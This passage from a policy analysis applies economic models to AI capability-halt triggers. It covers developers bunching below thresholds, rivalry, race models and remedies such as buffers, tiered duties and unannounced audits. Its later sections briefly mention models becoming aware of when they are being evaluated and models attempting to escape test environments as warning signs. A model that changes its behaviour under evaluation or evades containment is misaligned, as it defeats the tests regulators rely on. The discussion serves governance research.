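A developer with fine control would get closer to the trigger and be less likely to cross it by accident. Developers with large runs would be scattered between 86 and 100, while those with small runs would crowd between 95 and 100. Only the developers with small runs would produce the kind of spike economists look for.

Rivalry moves the stopping point by only three points, but it nearly doubles the risk the developer will accept on its last run. The trigger still deters the developer in this example, since the developer stops at 89. But half of the runs that start from 88 set off the halt, which the developer would have preferred to avoid.

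The effect of rivalry on a developer with small runs depends on how much a small lead is worth. If skipping a run of 3 points loses a quarter as much business as skipping a run of 12, the loss is 2.5 points and the developer still stops at 95. If all customers switch to whichever model is slightly better, skipping even a small run could lose the full 10. The developer would then run from as high as 96, with a 31 percent chance of crossing the trigger.

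Real developers probably fall between the large and small runs. They can stop pretraining close to a chosen log-perplexity, but not at a chosen level of ability. A halt based on dangerous abilities would therefore produce more accidental crossings than one based on log-perplexity.

### Halts on one developer and halts on all

In the model, a developer loses a fixed amount from a halt, but the actual loss depends on who has to stop. If the halt applies only to the developer that crosses the trigger, that developer stops making progress while its rivals keep training and may overtake it in the market. It therefore has a strong reason to stay below the trigger.

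*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game with a similar structure. In each round, two companies choose between safe and unsafe development, and the unsafe choice always brings the higher immediate payoff. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, so it averages nine rounds. When it ends, only the winner, or both companies if they tie, can suffer a setback, and the chance of one grows with the number of unsafe choices the company made.

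A halt that applies only to the developer that crosses the trigger also puts the risk on whoever is ahead. A developer might therefore prefer to be a close second and learn from the leader's experience how accurate the test is. But this kind of halt does little for safety if the next developer soon reaches the same level.

If one developer's crossing halts everyone, its rivals can no longer overtake it. Suppose 25 of the 40 points a halt costs the developer in the example are business lost to rivals that keep training. A general halt would then cost it only 15 points. It would accept up to an 80 percent chance of crossing and run from as high as 92, where the chance is 79 percent. If holding back also lost it 10 points to a rival, its gain from running would be 22 points, more than the halt would cost, and it would run even if it were certain to cross.

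Some critics of a slowdown make this point about today's leading developers. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's call to pace development would benefit Anthropic and other established companies at the expense of newcomers. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes similar criticism from China's Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Both are opinion pieces, and neither shows that Anthropic made its proposal for this reason. But leaders do have this incentive if a halt freezes developers where they are. A limit that rivals are still allowed to reach has the opposite effect, because the leader waits while the others catch up.

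A general halt also deters a developer less if someone else is likely to set it off. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the argument about a catastrophe that would harm every competitor. Let W be the value of arriving first, L the value of arriving second, and D the loss from the catastrophe. If one of the two will arrive whatever the other does, a competitor compares

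(W − D) − (L − D) = W − L

The loss cancels out however large it is, contrary to the common intuition that a big enough disaster would make everyone cautious. The same reasoning applies to a halt on everyone, but only to the extent that a crossing is inevitable. If a rival has a 50 percent chance of setting off the halt anyway, a developer that holds back avoids the loss from the halt only half the time. In the example, its own crossing then adds only 20 points to its expected loss, and it runs from as high as 89 instead of 85.

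A developer that crosses the trigger also imposes losses on the others. Suppose four developers would each lose 40 points in a general halt. If they decided together, they would weigh the gain of 12 against a total loss of 160 and accept at most a 7.5 percent chance of a halt. They would stop at 81, five points lower than a developer that considers only its own loss.

More developers make this worse. If five developers each do a run with a 10 percent chance of crossing, the chance that at least one crosses is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) refers to the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor may determine the outcome for everyone. It also suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

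### What models of AI races add

Formal models of AI races don't include a halt trigger, but they examine when competitors slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers as AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to use for making models more capable. A developer that goes faster is more likely to win the market, and it bears only part of the extra danger it creates for everyone.

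In Gan's calibration, racing developers get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. A common rule would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the risk to 4.1 percent. If only one developer adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, so most of the reduction in risk requires a rule that binds everyone.

These figures depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of competition so that racing developers would spend half their computing on capability research. The contribution of competition also depends on the order of the calculation. If the contest for the market is removed first, more than 90 percent of the gap in risk closes, but competition's average contribution over both possible orders is 65 percent. With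 a starting risk of 25 percent instead of 75, that average falls to 44 percent. Competition matters a great deal in all of these versions, but much of that result comes from the model's assumptions.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask whether two firms could restrain themselves without a government. In their model, each firm can change its speed of development at any time, up to a maximum of 1. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and similar preparation, rises at a constant speed g. Whenever the leading firm's capability is above this threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β.

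The outcome depends on the effective hazard λ, which summarises the danger of racing as a constant rate:

- If λ < (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and lasting restraint from a tied start at the safety threshold is impossible in the main class of strategies that Fudenberg and Koh study.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint are both stable.
- If λ > (1 − g)α, restraint is stable and unlimited racing is not.

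In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, which puts the firms in the middle range. Both would prefer restraint, but each wants to slow down only if the other will too. A leader that slows until its rival catches up, and then finds the rival still racing, earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start.

This result weakens the prediction that competition must produce a rush. In the middle range, a law could change behaviour mainly by convincing each firm that the other would comply, and the penalty might not need to be enormous. But the model has only two firms, and both know exactly where the safety threshold is. With five developers and an uncertain threshold, each would find it harder to tell whether the others were holding back.

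Fudenberg and Koh also find that in some cases the leader races to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until its rival or the safety research catches up. It goes past the threshold because it will accept a little more danger for a little more capability. An outside observer might mistake the pause for compliance with a safety limit, although the leader has already passed it.

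### Effort moves to what nobody measures

Steering is an old problem in the economics of pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. It begins with a dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not cover. Similarly, a factory worker paid by the piece may make more parts but take less care of the machine.

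In their model, attention is limited, so a stronger reward for one task draws effort from the others. The harder it is to measure the other tasks, the weaker the reward for the measured one should be. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage that does not depend on measured performance.

A capability trigger reverses the incentive by penalising the activity it measures. A developer near the trigger would do less of that activity and more of others. How much this slows progress depends on how well the other activities can replace the measured one. Suppose a developer has 100 units of effort to divide between pretraining, which the trigger measures, and reinforcement learning, which it doesn't. The developer would normally put 50 into each, but the trigger limits pretraining to 20, which leaves 80 for reinforcement learning.

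| How the activities combine | Progress with 50 and 50 | Progress with 20 and 80 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each contributes separately | √50 + √50 = 14.1 | √20 + √80 = 13.4 | 5% |
| Each depends on the other | √(50 × 50) = 50 | √(20 × 80) = 40 | 20% |

In the first row, cutting the measured activity by 60 percent hardly slows the developer. The second row is closer to Pachocki's view that pretraining produces new abilities and later training mostly draws them out. OpenAI's record from 2023 to 2025 looks more like the first row, because its models improved greatly while their log-perplexity barely changed. The opportunity to improve models this way may have been temporary. According to thezvi, pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and there was a huge leap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

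Developers have also shifted between activities when no rule required it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports, based on Epoch AI's estimates, that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had a limited number of chips and had found more efficient ways to get performance from compute. Continuing the earlier trend in pretraining compute would have tied up about half of its chips for three months. A regulator who saw a similar drop after a halt law took effect could not assume the law had caused it.

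Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest also directing effort by restricting the competing tasks. Employers use such restrictions most when performance is hard to measure. For example, they may forbid a salesperson to sell other companies' products. A regulator could likewise cap the computing power that a developer near the trigger uses for reinforcement learning, without measuring what the model learned. The cap would stop some useful training too, and the regulator would have to know which activities to restrict. An employer usually knows more about what else its staff might be doing than a regulator would know about a developer.

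### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Helps most against | Does little about | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger set below the dangerous level | Stopping just short, accidental crossing | Under-reporting, steering | Stops some safe models |
| Duties that rise in steps | Stopping short | Steering | Weaker deterrence |
| Several indicators | Steering | Attempts to move the line | More false alarms |
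| Unannounced outside tests | Under-reporting | Stopping short | Outsiders need access to secret models |
| Regular revision of the trigger | Steering through known gaps | Stopping short | Lobbying, and haste before a tightening |

If developers will crowd just below the trigger, a regulator can leave a buffer between the trigger and the dangerous level that is wide enough for crowding to do no harm. The buffer also has to cover runs that overshoot. In the example, a developer that runs from 85 lands at 97 on average and has about a 2 percent chance of landing above 107, which is two standard deviations higher. A buffer of 7 points would therefore keep the chance that its last run passes the dangerous level to about 2 percent. If the developer has a rival, its last run may start from 88, and the buffer has to be 10 points. If runs are small, 1 point is enough.

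So a regulator could allow a smaller buffer to developers that train in short stages and test after each one. This would reward finer control, which is useful in itself. But nobody knows where the dangerous level is, so nobody can say how large the buffer is either. Developers would also lobby harder against a buffer than against any other remedy, because it forbids models that no one claims are dangerous. A very large buffer would put the trigger below today's models and turn the conditional halt into something close to a default ban.

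**Steps.** Several smaller duties could replace one large notch. In the example, if one restriction worth 20 points began at 100 and another of the same size began at 120, a developer would go ahead with a run from as high as 89, despite a 58 percent chance of crossing the first line. With four steps worth 10 points each, spaced 20 points apart, it would never stop, because the average gain of 12 would always exceed the expected loss.

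Bunching disappears in that case because the rule no longer deters anyone. That would be a good result for a duty such as reporting, which regulators want developers to accept while they keep building, but a poor one for a halt, which is meant to stop them. Steps are therefore most useful below the halt, where they can bring in testing and security early without giving developers a strong reason to hide their progress.

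Gan's model is a reason not to rely on the lower steps alone. Requiring every developer to devote 25 percent of its computing to safety, five times the assumed share, reduces the risk of catastrophe only from 75 to 53.6 percent, because developers keep racing. The common limit on speed reduces it far more. These results again depend on Gan's assumptions about how productive safety research is.

A halt trigger that measures log-perplexity, performance on long programming tasks and biology tests, and training compute leaves developers fewer ways to improve a model that it would miss. How the rule combines these indicators matters more than how many it uses. The American chip rule of 2022 applied only to chips that reached both of its limits. Nvidia would have found it much harder to design around if reaching either limit had been enough.

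But a halt that any single indicator can set off will produce false alarms. If each of ten tests has a 5 percent chance of wrongly putting a safe model above its limit, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Test errors for the same model tend to be correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be high enough to make developers and governments lose patience with the system.

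*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) offers a way to limit this by using an easily measured quantity only as a first filter. The American Environmental Protection Agency, for example, begins a thorough assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level. For AI, a threshold in log-perplexity or training compute could trigger an investigation, and a wider set of tests could then determine whether training must stop. A developer would have less reason to stay below the first threshold, because crossing it would not by itself bring a halt. The drawback is that the investigation would take time, and the developer might continue training during it unless the rule made it wait.

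In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the large companies that develop AI models instead of the models themselves. They point out that a system's abilities now depend on several models, the software around them and the computing used to run them. A developer could not escape these duties by adjusting one model. Lawmakers would still need to set a size threshold for companies, and smaller developers might bunch below it. This approach suits continuing duties such as security and reporting better than a halt, which needs a triggering event.

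**Unannounced outside tests.** A developer that hides a crossing avoids the halt unless someone finds out. If outsiders have a chance d of discovering it, and the developer would then face both the halt and a penalty F, honesty pays when

d × (40 + F) > 40

The penalty has to exceed 120 points, three times the cost of the halt, if the chance of discovery is 25 percent, but only 40 points if the chance is 50 percent. Better detection can therefore replace very large fines, which governments may hesitate to impose on a company they depend on.

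Two of Amodei's five principles for an American law would make discovery more likely: mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). Outsiders currently have little information. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run the company postponed, or will see the day the run starts.

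Restraint may also be easier to sustain if developers find out sooner when a rival breaks it. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms whose progress stays hidden until they release a model. For some kinds of risk, when the danger is in the middle range, restraint lasts only if this hidden period is short enough, because a long one lets a firm build a large lead before its rival can respond. Regular outside tests could shorten the period if rivals learned whether each developer was complying, even if they didn't see the scores.

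Tests have limits that better access doesn't remove. Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when they are being evaluated. Each evaluator with access to an unreleased model could also leak it. And audits don't slow a developer that reports honestly. Gan applies the model to the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 and concludes that the accord would not slow the race, since it audits safety without limiting speed.

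*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) tested unpredictable audits in a computer simulation. Eighty simulated firms repeatedly chose among seven strategies, ranging from doing more than the law required to openly breaking it, and learned which were profitable. The next table shows the share of firms that ended up just inside the legal limit and an index of the harm they caused.

| Rule | Share just inside the limit | Harm |
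|---|---|---|
| Vague and fixed | 36.7% | 0.175 |
| Clear and fixed | 41.1% | 0.202 |
| Clear, with a limit that moves in response to harm or crowding | 40.9% | 0.194 |
| Clear, with a moving limit, random audit margins and a check on actual harm | 38.0% | 0.177 |

The last design used no more audits than the regulator's existing budget allowed. Most of its benefit came from checking actual harm. Removing that check raised harm to 0.197, while removing the random margins raised it only to 0.179. Loophole exploitation became slightly more common than under a clear, fixed rule, at 12.6 percent of choices instead of 11.4.

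He chose the gains and losses from each strategy, so the simulation shows only that such a pattern can arise. It does suggest putting more effort into finding out what models do in use than into keeping the test date secret. But checking outcomes works after some harm has occurred, which is a problem for a halt. Regulators could look for smaller signs first, such as attempts to escape a test environment, but they might see none before a serious accident.

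*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says thresholds should be flexible and easy to update because the technology changes so quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a regulator could keep up. Revising a trigger also does little to reduce bunching. British firms bunched below the VAT threshold as it rose from year to year, and in He's simulation a moving limit barely changed the share of firms just inside it.

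Regulators can revise a trigger to close a gap that developers have already found, as the American government did when it added memory bandwidth to its chip limits. But if developers expect a tighter trigger next year, they have a reason to train their most capable models this year. A trigger that rises in step with safety research gives them more reason to wait. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress in safety favours restraint because a firm that holds back gives up less growth.

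Companies will also try to influence the revisions, and they don't all want a higher threshold. David Sacks, who co-chairs the American president's council of science advisers, accused Anthropic of lobbying for a law that would apply from 10²⁵ FLOP. According to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, Sacks argued that this would burden smaller competitors, since frontier models use about 100 times as much compute. This is an opponent's allegation. In Europe, an industry submission had asked for the same threshold to rise tenfold. A company's preferred threshold may depend on whether it expects the rule to restrict its own models or its rivals'.

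One safeguard would be to publish the conditions for loosening a trigger before any developer reaches it. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports that Pachocki proposes something similar, a standard that sets both the first limit and the milestones for exceeding it. Fixing the conditions early would make it harder to relax the limit for a particular company's next model. But regulators would have to write them before knowing what that model could do.
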